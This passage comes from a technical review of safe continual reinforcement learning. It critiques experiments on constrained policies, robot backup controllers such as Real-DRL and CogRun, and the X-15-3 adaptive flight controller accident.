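| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 0.88 | 130,253 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 0.79 | 126,259 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
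| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 886 | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 1,010 | 0.12 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 312 | 0.14 | 25,014 |

EWC without a penalty did little to improve safety. It lowered the total cost by 13 per cent on the cheetah but raised it by a fifth on the ant, probably because the ant ran better. The ant's final reward also rose, from 3,282 to 3,645. CF-EWC gave almost the same costs as plain EWC in both cases.

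CPO cut the cheetah's total cost by 93 per cent but lost the most reward between visits. CPPO-PID also kept the cost low, and its forgetting score equals plain PPO's, so constrained training does not necessarily cause heavy forgetting. EWC did not improve on PPO's forgetting score either.

Safe EWC had the lowest total cost on both runners, the cheetah and the ant. On the cheetah, its lead over CPO was small compared with the standard deviations (393 ± 452 against 496 ± 110). The difference was clearer on the ant (312 ± 66 against 886 ± 86). Experience replay looks safe on the cheetah mainly because its policy was slow, and it ran out of memory on the other two plants.

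On the arm, no algorithm combined a low cost with a high success rate. Safe EWC completed 14 per cent of its attempts and CPO 85 per cent. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost and the best forgetting score, −0.618, but it succeeded in only 1 per cent of its attempts, so it had very little performance to lose.

### Violations after a change of task

The safety rules never changed, but costs rose at the start of new tasks under every method whose cost curves Coursey and colleagues compare.

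The clearest case is CPO on the arm, where the cost spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later in the sequence. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes.

Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the second spike but not the first, because the policy had never trained on the button task and so had no safe way of reaching the button to forget. It had learned to get past a mug on the way to a faucet, and this apparently did not carry over to a new goal. Training curves alone can't show whether the second spike was a returning violation, since the mug's position is random and the policy is still exploring. One could test this by running a saved copy of the policy from the end of the first button visit with the mug positions from the start of the second.

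Neither spike contradicts the CPO theorem, which compares two policies on the same task with the same dynamics. When the task changes, the old policy's expected cost, which was acceptable for the faucet, may be far above the limit for the button. A restriction on updates cannot prevent violations that happen before the first update. C-TRPO, a later method that *CSPO* (2026) describes, builds the constraint into its measure of distance between policies. If the current policy is unsafe, C-TRPO reduces the cost before it goes back to maximizing reward, but this also begins only after the cost has risen. Certified parameter regions, which keep a policy safe on an earlier task, could in principle prevent the second spike but not the first.

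For the simulated runners, staying under the same speed limit can require different actions when the body changes. Torques that move a damaged cheetah at 3 m/s may well push a repaired one past the 3.2 m/s limit. If so, a policy can break the unchanged limit by repeating its earlier actions.

Safe EWC showed no such spikes on the arm, and Coursey and colleagues credit it with maintaining the safety constraint. They add that it probably favours safety over performance, since an arm is less likely to hit the mug if it seldom reaches for the button. On the button task, however, CPO succeeded every time with a total cost of 8,388, while Safe EWC succeeded 39 per cent of the time with a total cost of 42,172. Despite its spikes, CPO thus had about a fifth of Safe EWC's total cost, though both figures vary widely between seeds. With real coffee, the first spill matters more than the total, so the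 spikes would still be a disadvantage of CPO.

### Doubts about the comparison

The study measures forgetting by reward, or by success on the arm, but not by cost. A cost measure would be easy to compute by subtracting the average cost at the end of one visit from the average cost at the start of the next. Without it, the only evidence that safe behaviour disappears between visits is a few curves. The existing forgetting scores don't show whether safety was lost, because a policy can become slower without becoming less safe, and vice versa.

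The unit of the total cost is also unclear. It is defined as the sum of the costs of all training steps. On the intact cheetah, plain PPO reached a final reward of 3,892 per episode, which implies an average speed of at least 3.9 m/s if episodes have the usual 1,000 steps. At that speed it would break the limit hundreds of times per episode, and a visit contains about a thousand episodes, yet the reported total per visit is only 20,007. The totals are probably sums of log entries, each averaged over many episodes. They can still be used to compare algorithms on one plant by ratio, but they are not counts of unsafe steps.

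The constrained algorithms were allowed to incur a cost of up to 25 per episode. Safe EWC has no such allowance, and its reward falls with every unsafe step. Part of its advantage over CPO may come from this difference in objectives. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure called *constraint violation regret*, which counts only the expected cost above the limit. A policy whose expected cost was exactly 25 in every episode would have zero regret but a substantial total cost.

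Koprulu and colleagues also found that the order of tasks affects how many violations occur in training. In a simulated maze, an automatic curriculum that ignored cost placed early goals inside hazardous areas. Their own version avoided this by starting with low-cost goals, though nobody can choose the order in which a real robot's parts fail. Coursey and colleagues tested only one order per plant, so their totals might differ with another.

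#### Limits and penalties on the arm

Coursey and colleagues kept the limit of 25 for the arm, where the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, because a tilt of 25 degrees "should be fine". But CPO compares the limit with the total cost of an episode, which has 500 steps. A mug tilted by one degree throughout would give a total of 500, and a mug lying flat for a single step would add 90. The limit was therefore close to a ban on touching the mug, which may help explain why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID rarely finished a task. It can't be the full explanation, since CPO succeeded 85 per cent of the time under the same limit.

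Safe EWC has a similar problem of scale. The researchers chose its factor of 5 in 2025 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost, when an unsafe step had a cost of 1. They kept that factor for the arm, where each step with the mug lying flat has a cost of 90 and so takes 450 points off the reward. A smaller factor might have produced more successes but also more spilled coffee.

#### What makes Safe EWC safer

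Safe EWC combines a memory of old weights with a penalty on cost. The study tests PPO alone, PPO with EWC, and PPO with both EWC and the penalty. It doesn't test PPO with only the penalty, so the contribution of memory remains unknown. Since EWC by itself barely affected the cheetah's cost and increased the ant's, the penalty probably accounts for most of Safe EWC's reduction in cost. However, in 2025 Coursey and colleagues observed that Safe EWC had higher costs than CPO on the intact cheetah at first but lower costs by the fourth visit, which suggests that something carried over between visits.

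Another test moved the penalty from the reward into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The total cost rose, and Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty term was too weak compared with the other loss terms. However, even a weak term would have changed the results at least slightly, and the row for this version is identical to the row for PPO with EWC, including the standard deviations. Both have a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, forgetting of 0.242 and a total cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4.

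The term probably had no effect on training, though this is only an inference from the numbers. The recorded cost of a past step is a fixed number. Adding five times that number to the loss raises the loss by the same amount for every setting of the weights, so the gradient, which determines how the weights change, stays the same. With the same seeds, training would then be identical whether the factor was 5 or 5,000. The cost affects training only if it is multiplied by something that depends on the weights, such as the new policy's probability of the costly action, as PPO-Lag does. A copying error in the table would also explain the match.

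#### Seeds, reruns and announced changes

On the arm, the standard deviations often exceed the averages. For example, plain PPO's total cost is 112,210 ± 245,724. Part of this spread comes from pooling three different tasks, but it persists within single tasks, and five seeds give only a rough estimate of a quantity that varies so much.

Some results also differ between the two papers. On the cheetah without its front leg, the totals in the 2025 paper were 630 for CPO and 17 for Safe EWC. In the 2026 paper they were 39 and 359, so the ranking reversed after the researchers retuned the algorithms. For the ant, the printed rewards and costs for CPO are identical in both papers on every task. Those figures probably come from the same runs, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first paper's CPO results for the ant.

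The tuning may have favoured the continual algorithms. The researchers tuned them on the first two tasks and a return to the first, but tuned the constrained algorithms on the first task alone, so only the continual algorithms had settings chosen for their behaviour after a change.

Announcing the changes also helps EWC, which needs a signal for when to save the weights and importance scores. CPO uses no such signal. On a real plant, a late or missed detection could lead EWC to save weights from a policy that has already begun to adapt to the new conditions. Coursey and colleagues leave imperfect detection and hard constraints as open problems.

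### Constraints that follow the conditions

A fixed rule can become unsuitable when conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a safety layer, LILAC+, that adjusts the constraints along with the policy. Tomashevskiy tested it on a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed.

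The layer uses the current conditions and a forecast of the next ones in three ways. It changes the required gaps and closing speeds to suit the traffic. It estimates whether the controller can adapt in time. The author's review of the field had found no method that did this. It also converts a budget for the whole run into an allowance for each step.

For the second of these, the layer computes a ratio, ρ, by dividing the forecast change per step by the largest recent change from which the controller recovered without emergency action. If the forecast change is 2 units per step and the largest such recent change was 1, ρ is 2 and the layer tightens its limits.

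The allowance per step is

τ = (B/N) / (1 + a·R + b·max(0, ρ − 1)),

where B is the remaining budget, N the number of steps left, R the forecast risk, and a and b are weights. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to N to avoid division by zero.) With a budget of 10 and 50 steps to go, the basic allowance is 0.2. If R = 1, ρ = 2 and both weights are 1, it falls to 0.067. If each violation costs 1, then any allowance below 1 forbids violations altogether, and the soft budget has become a hard constraint. Whether the car can obey depends on having a safe action available, which the paper lists among its assumptions.

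| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

These figures are averages over 30 runs from ten seeds under the strongest changes. Fixed constraints removed 97 per cent of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remainder but reduced the reward by a further 8 per cent. The full combination of mechanisms had fewer violations than any of the partial versions tested.

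The counts apply to the policy and the safety layer together, since the layer replaces any action it considers inadmissible. The detector reads the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the layer receives both the new conditions and the time they begin, whereas the announcements in the study by Coursey and colleagues gave only the time. A real car would have to infer the conditions from its sensors, and a wrong inference would produce the wrong constraints. Tomashevskiy calls for stronger safe-learning baselines and tests in more domains.

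### When safe behaviour removes the dangerous examples

Training data can lose information about hazards even if the plant and the task stay the same. *Hazard Compression*, a 2026 paper, shows this for generative replay, in which a diffusion model trains on recorded steps and then generates synthetic steps to enlarge the training set.

A Lagrangian penalty suppresses violations, so fewer dangerous steps enter the store of recent experience. The diffusion model retrains periodically on that store and gradually stops producing dangerous examples. DiffHz, the paper's score for how well the model still represents the dangerous region, fell from 13.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent under the penalty. The policy then trains on data with almost no dangerous examples, and has little to keep it from drifting back towards violations.

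The proposed remedy is to store rare dangerous steps in a separate memory and include them whenever the diffusion model is retrained. This brought the score back up to 8.6 per cent, about two thirds of its original value, and reduced violations by 99.8 per cent on a running task with a speed limit.

A second task failed for a different reason, *integral windup*, in which a multiplier that accumulates past excess can become far too large. If the cost exceeds its limit by 10 for 100 updates, the accumulated excess is 1,000. If the cost then falls to 5 below the limit, the excess takes 200 updates to return to zero, and during that time the penalty is stronger than the current cost justifies. DiffHz stayed high, so the diffusion model had not lost the dangerous region. Raising the multiplier gradually at the start and capping the size of the updates recovered 99.6 per cent of the reward of unconstrained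 training, with 76 per cent less cost.

The paper recommends tracking DiffHz and the multiplier, because a low DiffHz score indicates that the generator has lost the hazards and a runaway multiplier indicates a control problem. Windup may also help explain CPPO-PID's 1 per cent success rate on the arm, and a plot of its multiplier would show whether windup occurred.

The memory of dangerous steps is harder to fill on a physical machine. The examples have to come from actual violations, near misses or simulation, and a backup controller makes real examples even rarer.

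## Experiments on one plant over successive episodes

In 2024, Cao and colleagues tested single-plant continual learning with the SeC-Learning Machine on a cart-pole and a four-legged robot. Three later studies used related designs. In 2025, Cai and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on rough ground, and Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a physical robot and in simulation. In August 2026, Cai and colleagues tested CogRun in real forests.

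Yanbing Mao and Yihao Cai co-wrote all four papers. They also helped develop the Runtime Learning Machine (RLM), and Mao helped develop Phy-DRL. The studies use both as baselines. The four sets of results are not independent of one another, because the same people chose the terrain, tuned the competing methods and decided what counted as a failure. One advantage of this overlap is that the developers of a framework know how to run it properly.

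Other groups have also trained legged robots outside the simulator. Cai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Laura Smith and others that fine-tuned walking policies in the real world, but none of the four papers uses it as a baseline. Several of the baselines come from other groups, but Mao, Cai and their co-authors ran those tests too. Replication by a separate team would be more informative than a fifth study by the same team.

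### A cart-pole with unfamiliar friction

For the cart-pole test, Cao and colleagues moved a pre-trained policy to their second simulation, with its unfamiliar friction, and judged each run by the safety envelope instead of the wider limits of 0.9 m and 0.8 radians. They compared three controllers:

- the pre-trained policy, with no further training;
- the same policy after continual learning on the new plant without a backup;
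- the SeC-Learning Machine, in which the policy keeps learning and has a backup.

Cao and colleagues saved copies of the two learning controllers after two, three, four and five episodes, so each copy had at most about four minutes of practice. At each stage, they drew phase plots of all three controllers from three starting states.

In these plots, the state left the envelope under the pre-trained policy and under continual learning without a backup, but never under the SeC-Learning Machine. The policy therefore already had this weakness when it left the simulator, and up to five episodes of unprotected training did not reliably remove it. Cao and colleagues describe the results for each controller rather than for each starting state, so their account does not show whether any start that was safe under the pre-trained policy became unsafe after an update.

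The comparison also leaves two possible explanations for the SeC-Learning Machine's safe trajectories: its backup can take over during the test, and its learner has trained on the backup's actions. Testing the trained learner with the backup switched off, as a fourth controller, would separate the two effects. This would have been easy to add, because the "real" cart-pole was a simulation and a fall would have done no damage.

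Cao and colleagues also plot the reward during training for five random seeds. With the backup, the reward rises faster and more steadily. Part of this difference may come from the backup's actions rather than from learning, because the backup controls some of the steps in these episodes and its actions tend to earn a good safety reward.

### Fifteen-second runs on a physical robot

The physical robot was a Unitree A1, a four-legged machine about the size of a dog. Before the test, Cao and colleagues trained its policy in a simulator with random forces and delays, a ground friction of 0.7 and a commanded body height of 0.24 m. They lowered the speed command from 0.6 to 0.35 m/s for the real robot. Each episode lasted 15 seconds, so 20 episodes came to five minutes of walking.

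The robot had four safety limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Yaw, the direction in which the body points | Within 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Yaw rate | At most 0.3 rad/s |
| Forward speed | Within 0.35 m/s of the command |
| Body height | Within 0.12 m of the command |

The speed limit allows anything from 0 to 0.7 m/s, so a robot that stands still is just within it. A safe run can therefore be unsuccessful, and plots of the speed help in judging both safety and success.

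Cao and colleagues again compared three controllers: the pre-trained policy, one that had continued to learn on the robot for 20 episodes without a backup, and the SeC-Learning Machine in its first episode. From the plots and a video, they conclude that only the SeC-Learning Machine guaranteed the robot's safety.

Cao and colleagues compared the first episode of the SeC-Learning Machine with a policy that had 20 episodes of practice. They chose the first episode because the learner could hardly have become safe within 15 seconds, which makes it a demanding test of the whole system. The comparison with the pre-trained policy is more useful. In episode 1, the learner in the SeC-Learning Machine is almost the same as that policy, so the main difference between the two runs is the backup. The result is good evidence that the backup worked, but it provides almost no evidence about learning.

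Cao and colleagues also plot episodes 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the SeC-Learning Machine, which with episode 1 cover a quarter of the five minutes. They report no violation in any of these runs, so there is no sign that violations persisted or emerged at the system level. But these plots, like the main comparison, leave out yaw and yaw rate. They also don't report how often the backup took over, so the later plots could equally reflect a learner that had improved or a backup that took over as often as at the start.

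The takeover threshold for s′Ps is 0.65 in the main text but 0.6 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the test would have to choose between them.

#### The same test with Real-DRL

In 2025, Mao and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with Real-DRL, using the same robot model, commands and episode length. Hongpeng Cao, the earlier study's lead author, helped with it. Again, the system with a backup kept the robot safe and the pre-trained policy did not.

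Mao and colleagues loosened the safety limits in the 2025 study. They dropped both yaw limits and let the speed differ from the command by up to 0.6 m/s, so any speed from 0.25 m/s backwards to 0.95 m/s forwards was acceptable. A robot that sped up to 0.8 m/s would have broken the 2024 limits but not the 2025 ones. The two studies therefore can't establish whether Real-DRL or the SeC-Learning Machine is safer.

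Mao and colleagues also subjected the robot to five disturbances that had never occurred in its training:

- random noise added to the learner's actions;
- a payload of about 4 pounds dropped on its back;
- a kick;
- a sideways push;
- a fault in the computer that interrupts control.

They combined these in three ways, with the noise present each time, and report that the robot stayed safe. This is a valuable test because emerging violations are most likely under new conditions. However, the result applies to the learner and backup together. The noise is meant to make the learner's actions worse, and the backup is meant to catch such actions. For most of these disturbances, it would be good to know what the learner would have done alone.

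### Rough ground in simulation

A physical robot can withstand only a limited number of falls, which is one reason to use simulation. Cai and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 robot over 4,500 episodes in Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator. The robot had to follow four waypoints across uneven ground with loose stones, large rocks and trees. Its speed had to stay within 0.4 m/s of the commanded 0.4 m/s, and its body height within 0.15 m of 0.3 m.

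Cai and colleagues compared their framework with its backup alone and with two learners that have no backup. One, CLF-DRL, uses a reward that favours stability and learns its whole policy from data. The other, Phy-DRL, is the physics-regulated method from 2023, which adds a network's output to a linear action. They tested copies after 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500 episodes.

| Controller | Training episodes | Fell | Collided | Waypoints followed | Travel time |
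|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | 1,500 | Yes | Yes | 0 | – |
| CLF-DRL | 3,000 | Yes | No | 0 | – |
| CLF-DRL | 4,500 | Yes | No | 1 | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1,500 | Yes | No | 0 | – |
| Phy-DRL | 3,000 | No | Yes | 2 | – |
| Phy-DRL | 4,500 | No | No | 4 | 56.6 s |
| Framework with backup | 1,500 | No | Yes | 2 | – |
| Framework with backup | 3,000 | No | No | 4 | 48.6 s |
| Framework with backup | 4,500 | No | No | 4 | 45.4 s |
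| Backup alone | None | No | No | 4 | 59.3 s |

This table is the closest thing in the four papers to a record of violations over successive updates. Under CLF-DRL, the robot fell in all three tests, so the violation persisted. Under the framework with a backup, the robot collided after 1,500 episodes but not after 3,000 or 4,500, so the violation disappeared.

Phy-DRL's results are harder to interpret. The copy trained for 1,500 episodes fell, the one trained for 3,000 collided with the obstacle, and the one trained for 4,500 did neither. The 1,500-episode copy fell before it had followed a single waypoint, so it probably never reached the obstacle. The later collision may well reflect a weakness that the 1,500-episode copy already had, rather than one that emerged with further training. Telling these apart would require placing the 1,500-episode copy just in front of the obstacle.

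The framework's collision after 1,500 episodes is consistent with its safety theorem, because the stated limits cover only speed and height, and a robot can walk into a tree while staying within both. The backup takes over only when speed or height nears its limit, so the tree itself would not trigger it. A separate navigation module was responsible for avoiding obstacles. The backup alone followed the planned route without a collision, so the learner's actions probably contributed to this one.

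Each entry in the table is a single yes or no, and several runs per copy would make the results firmer. Cai and colleagues do not say whether the backup was active while they tested the framework's copies. If it was, the two clean results reflect the copies and the backup together. It is also unclear why the paper marks the Phy-DRL run after 4,500 episodes as unsuccessful, since the table lists no fall, no collision, all four waypoints reached and a travel time.

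#### Ice on the course

Mao and colleagues used a similar course in Isaac Gym, with patches of unexpected ice. This time, Real-DRL learned from scratch. After 4,500 episodes, only Real-DRL and its backup controller running alone finished the course without a fall or collision, in 45.3 and 55.5 seconds respectively.

Among the baselines, CLF-DRL fell before the first waypoint and Phy-DRL collided after one. Neural Simplex collided after two waypoints, and runtime assurance fell after two. Both of the latter have a backup controller. Mao and colleagues argue that such backups rely on a fixed model of the plant, which can be badly wrong on changing ground, whereas their own backup updates its model from the latest state at each takeover. The results fit that explanation, but there is only one per method.

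Comparing the two studies also gives some idea of how reliable single entries are. After 4,500 episodes, Phy-DRL followed all four waypoints cleanly in the first study but collided after the first waypoint in the second. The ice or a different random seed in training may have caused the difference, but one run of each isn't enough to tell which.

In both studies the backup completed the course by itself, so a run without violations by the whole system is weak evidence that the learner is safe. The learner was not needed for safety here, but its performance gains are a good reason to have one. Real-DRL took 18 per cent less time and used 19 per cent less energy than its backup alone. In the earlier study the reductions were 23 and 24 per cent.

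### Twenty trips on a forest path

In the CogRun experiments, Cai and colleagues let a four-legged robot learn in real forests, with all the computing on board. In the first of two tasks, the robot had to reach a goal about 30 m away, past trees, dips and holes hidden under leaves. The learner chose only the walking speed and direction, and a lower-level controller moved the legs. Cai and colleagues report that the robot did not collide or fall while it learned, and that within tens of episodes it reached the goal faster than the backup did alone. Their evidence is a video and reward curves.

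The second task was harder because the learner had to turn camera images directly into accelerations of the body. Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three earlier frameworks on a path of rounded stones and packed dirt, each over 20 consecutive trips. Two, Real-DRL and RLM, came from their own group. The third was model predictive shielding (MPS), which accepts the learner's action only if it predicts that a backup could still recover.

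| Framework | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| MPS | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| RLM | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

A dead zone is a place the robot can reach but can't cross safely. The paper prints "118/20" for the trips RLM completed, but the other entries in RLM's row imply that it completed 11.

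These are the most informative figures in the four papers because they are failure counts from a physical machine on difficult ground, whereas the earlier robot experiments relied on plots and videos. The robot fell or collided on about half of its trips with each of Real-DRL, MPS and RLM, and on none with CogRun.

In 2025, Real-DRL's developers described it as having "assured safety" and reported no violation on an indoor floor, even with kicks and falling payloads. A year later, two of them found that a robot using it lost its balance on 7 of 20 trips in a forest. Its theorem assumes that the error in the backup's model stays below a bound, and on a path of loose stones the error may well exceed that bound. The figure is more credible because researchers have little to gain from reporting failures of their own method, although in this case they were also presenting a successor.

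#### What made the difference

It is less clear why CogRun did so much better. Its backup for this task combines the adaptive balance controller from Real-DRL with Interactive-FAR, another group's route planner for finding a way among movable obstacles. Since Real-DRL uses the same balance controller, the controller alone can't explain the difference in falls. The difference might come from the planner, if it led the robot around the worst stones, or from CogRun's way of mixing the learner's action with the backup's past actions. Cai and colleagues do not say whether the three baselines also had the planner.

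Early failures may also have led to later ones. A fall can end a trip early, as Cai and colleagues point out, so a learner that falls often collects less experience to learn from. Part of the gap after 20 trips could therefore come from a few bad trips at the beginning.

The table lists only total failures, so it doesn't show whether Real-DRL fell less often as the policy learned. Its seven falls could all have happened in the first ten trips, been spread evenly, or become more frequent over time. A list of outcomes by trip would show which pattern occurred and would take only a few lines.

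The totals also leave out violations of the stated limits. The robot was supposed to stay at least 1.2 m from obstacles, but a trip on which it passed half a metre from a tree counts as a success if it did not touch the tree. This is a reasonable way to count the most serious accidents, but it does not show how often the robot left the safety set, and CogRun's switching rule makes some brief departures likely.

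#### New ground and a simulated vehicle

In another test, Cai and colleagues let the robot learn for five episodes on the stone-and-dirt path. Without resetting the policy, they then ran it on a forest floor covered in leaves and branches and on a narrow path of dense cobblestones. They report that the robot remained safe in both places. The test directly checks for emerging violations on a physical robot, which is rare. They don't report returning the robot to the first path, so the test does not cover forgetting.

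They also ran a three-wheeled vehicle in a simulated forest to see which parts of CogRun matter. The vehicle had to stay at least 0.55 m from obstacles and avoid pitching or rolling too fast. One version of the learner drew its training examples at random. A second prioritized examples that were recent, common or similar to the present situation, and a third did the same but also mixed in the backup's past actions. Over five random seeds of 60 episodes each, the second version earned more reward than the first, and the third earned the most.

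Cai and colleagues describe the third version as significantly safer, but the figures they give are rewards. The reward is a sum of several terms, including terms for stability, distance from obstacles, speed and use of the backup, so a vehicle can raise it by driving faster without staying any farther from the trees. They ran 300 simulated episodes per version and could easily have counted violations, which would have been much easier to interpret.

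### Tests with the backup switched off

The most direct test of whether a learner has become safe is to let it run without help. On the physical robot, Cao and colleagues switched off the backup in episode 20 and compared video of the result with a run by the initial policy. They conclude that the learner had become safe within 300 seconds of practice, and their evidence for its own safety depends on this test. However, the appendix also plots episode 20 under the full SeC-Learning Machine, and the paper does not explain how the same episode could have run both with and without the backup.

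Mao and colleagues switched off the physical robot's backup in episodes 1 and 20 and reached the same conclusion. Testing the learner alone at two stages is better than testing it only at the end, because it can reveal a change. If the robot behaved unsafely without its backup in episode 1 but walked safely without it in episode 20, then the learner itself had stopped causing a violation, which a plot of the full system could not show.

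One of Cao and colleagues' baselines had practised on the robot for 20 episodes without a backup, and they concluded that it could not guarantee safety. The learner in the SeC-Learning Machine had about the same amount of practice, and in episode 20 it also ran without a backup. The main difference was that it had trained with one. Cao and colleagues do not compare the two, but the backup seems to have improved the learner as well as protecting the robot during training. There was only one run of each, and they judged the two partly on different evidence, but this comparison is fairer than the one with episode 1.

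Simulation gives some support to the same idea. In Mao and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, learners that trained on the backup's actions earned more reward, and sooner, than learners that did not. The results are averages over five random starting states. In another experiment, the researchers made dangerous situations rare during training. A learner that drew more of the backup's examples whenever the state was near a limit ended up safer than one that drew all its examples from a single store.

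#### What 15 seconds can test

A run without a backup tests the learner only in the states it visits. On a flat floor at a steady command, the learner may never get near the situations where the backup used to step in, so it could pass and still be unable to recover from a stumble. The kicks and payloads in the Real-DRL study would have tested this, but Mao and colleagues used them to test the whole system, not the learner alone.

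A harder test would use the log to start the learner in the states where the backup took over in earlier episodes. Engineers would need a way to reproduce those states on a walking robot, and probably a harness to prevent damage, but they would need neither for the cart-pole. Mao and colleagues switched off the cart-pole's backup in episodes 5 and 50, and report that the states clustered more tightly around the goal by episode 50. In a simulation, they could have tested a saved copy of the learner from hundreds of starting states after each of the 100 episodes, without affecting the training run.

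Cai and colleagues do not report testing CogRun's learner alone, and it is unclear what such a test would involve. If they only switched off the backup, CogRun would still mix the backup's past actions into the network's output. To test the network by itself, they would also have to remove the mixing. The result might be much worse, but that would not mean CogRun is less safe as a system.

### How often the backup steps in

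A decline in the backup's activity is a less risky sign of progress, but only Mao and colleagues, of the four teams, publish a record of it. They plot the activation ratio of the cart-pole's backup over 100 episodes and find that the backup rarely steps in after episode 50. This agrees with the test in episode 50, in which the learner did well alone.

The ratio and the test without a backup complement each other. The ratio covers many episodes but does not show what the learner would have done after a takeover. The test shows this, but only for one episode. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues give a comparable record for the physical robots, so the claim that the learner became safe within 20 episodes rests on the videos.

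A ratio also doesn't show how often the backup took over. If the backup is active on 20 steps out of 1,000, the ratio is 2 per cent whether it took over once for 20 steps after an unlucky push or 20 times for one step each. The second case is more worrying because the learner keeps returning to the edge of its permitted region. The ratio depends on the design too, because the SeC-Learning Machine's fixed dwell time can give a learner a higher ratio than it would have under Real-DRL.

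The ratio can fall for reasons that have little to do with safety. If the algorithm reduces its random exploration over time, the state will reach the limit less often even if the policy has not changed. Easier starting states would have the same effect. The ratio can also rise when the policy is no worse, since a robot that has moved to rougher ground may need more help.

A log of takeovers is therefore more informative than a ratio. For each takeover, it would contain the episode, the limit the state was approaching, the duration and the smallest margin reached. It could show, for instance, that takeovers for speed had stopped by episode 10 while those for body height had just begun. A single declining curve could easily hide the second trend, which might be the first sign of a violation emerging in the learner's policy.

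Much of this information probably exists already, because the robot's computer had to track backup steps during learning to apply CogRun's penalty for them. If the takeovers were listed for each trip, readers could check whether the robot needed less and less help over the 19 completed trips.

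## Records of adaptive controllers in service

In the experiments by Cao, Mao, Cai and their colleagues, each learning controller made at most a few tens of runs on a physical robot. A controller in service may run for months or years, under weather and faults that no tester chose. Long records can help reveal slow failures such as bursting, which a short test can easily miss.

Operating records are weaker evidence than experiments. Nobody can rerun the same flight with the previous controller, and many logs leave out the controller's internal variables. Investigators write up accidents, but often nobody counts the uneventful runs, so the failure rate cannot be calculated. The research aircraft X-15-3 and two commercial cooling plants are useful cases because their records avoid some of these problems.

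### The X-15-3 and its changing gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at about 14 km, its engine took it as high as 108 km, and it glided back to land. Control surfaces have almost no effect near the top of such a flight and a strong effect lower down, so no single gain suits the whole flight. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three aircraft, but the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically.

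NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller worked. The pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation. The controller compared this with the actual rate and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain is the constant of proportion. A high gain makes the aircraft follow commands closely, but above a critical value the control loop oscillates. The MH-96 was therefore designed to raise the gain until a slight oscillation appeared and then hold it there.

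Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

y = |filtered control signal| − set point.

The filter passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. These changes happen within a flight, so they are adaptation within one episode rather than learning across episodes.

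The rule raises the gain when there is no oscillation, which is not always safe. The X-15's control linkages had some slack, so very small movements never reached the control surfaces. In quiet flight the gain could drift above its critical value, and the next disturbance large enough to take up the slack would set off brief shaking. This resembles bursting and occurred years before Rohrs's work. Engineers changed the gain computer so that it cut the gain before the pilot could notice the shaking.

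Electrical noise and turbulence had the opposite effect. The filter did not distinguish them from oscillation, so they lowered the gain, sometimes when the pilot most needed it to be high.

Large commands caused the most dangerous error. They drove the electronics to their limits, where the signal flattened, so the filter did not detect the oscillation and the gain kept rising. A single pair of surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. An oscillation in pitch could use up all of their movement and leave none for roll. NASA reports that this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The final flight may be one of the two, but the problem had already occurred on at least one earlier flight.

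### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th and last flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timed sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The table converts their times to minutes and seconds after release.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of an experimental probe starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
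| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
| 1:33–1:53 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes beyond the specified angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its highest point, at about 80 km |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
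| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces between their limits at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams died in the accident. The investigation board speculated that disorientation played a part and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

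The X-15 Flight 3-65 accident is the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller, according to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. They re-examined it to reduce the risk to new vehicles. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes how the planned adaptive controller for one such vehicle, the Space Launch System rocket, borrows ideas from the X-15.

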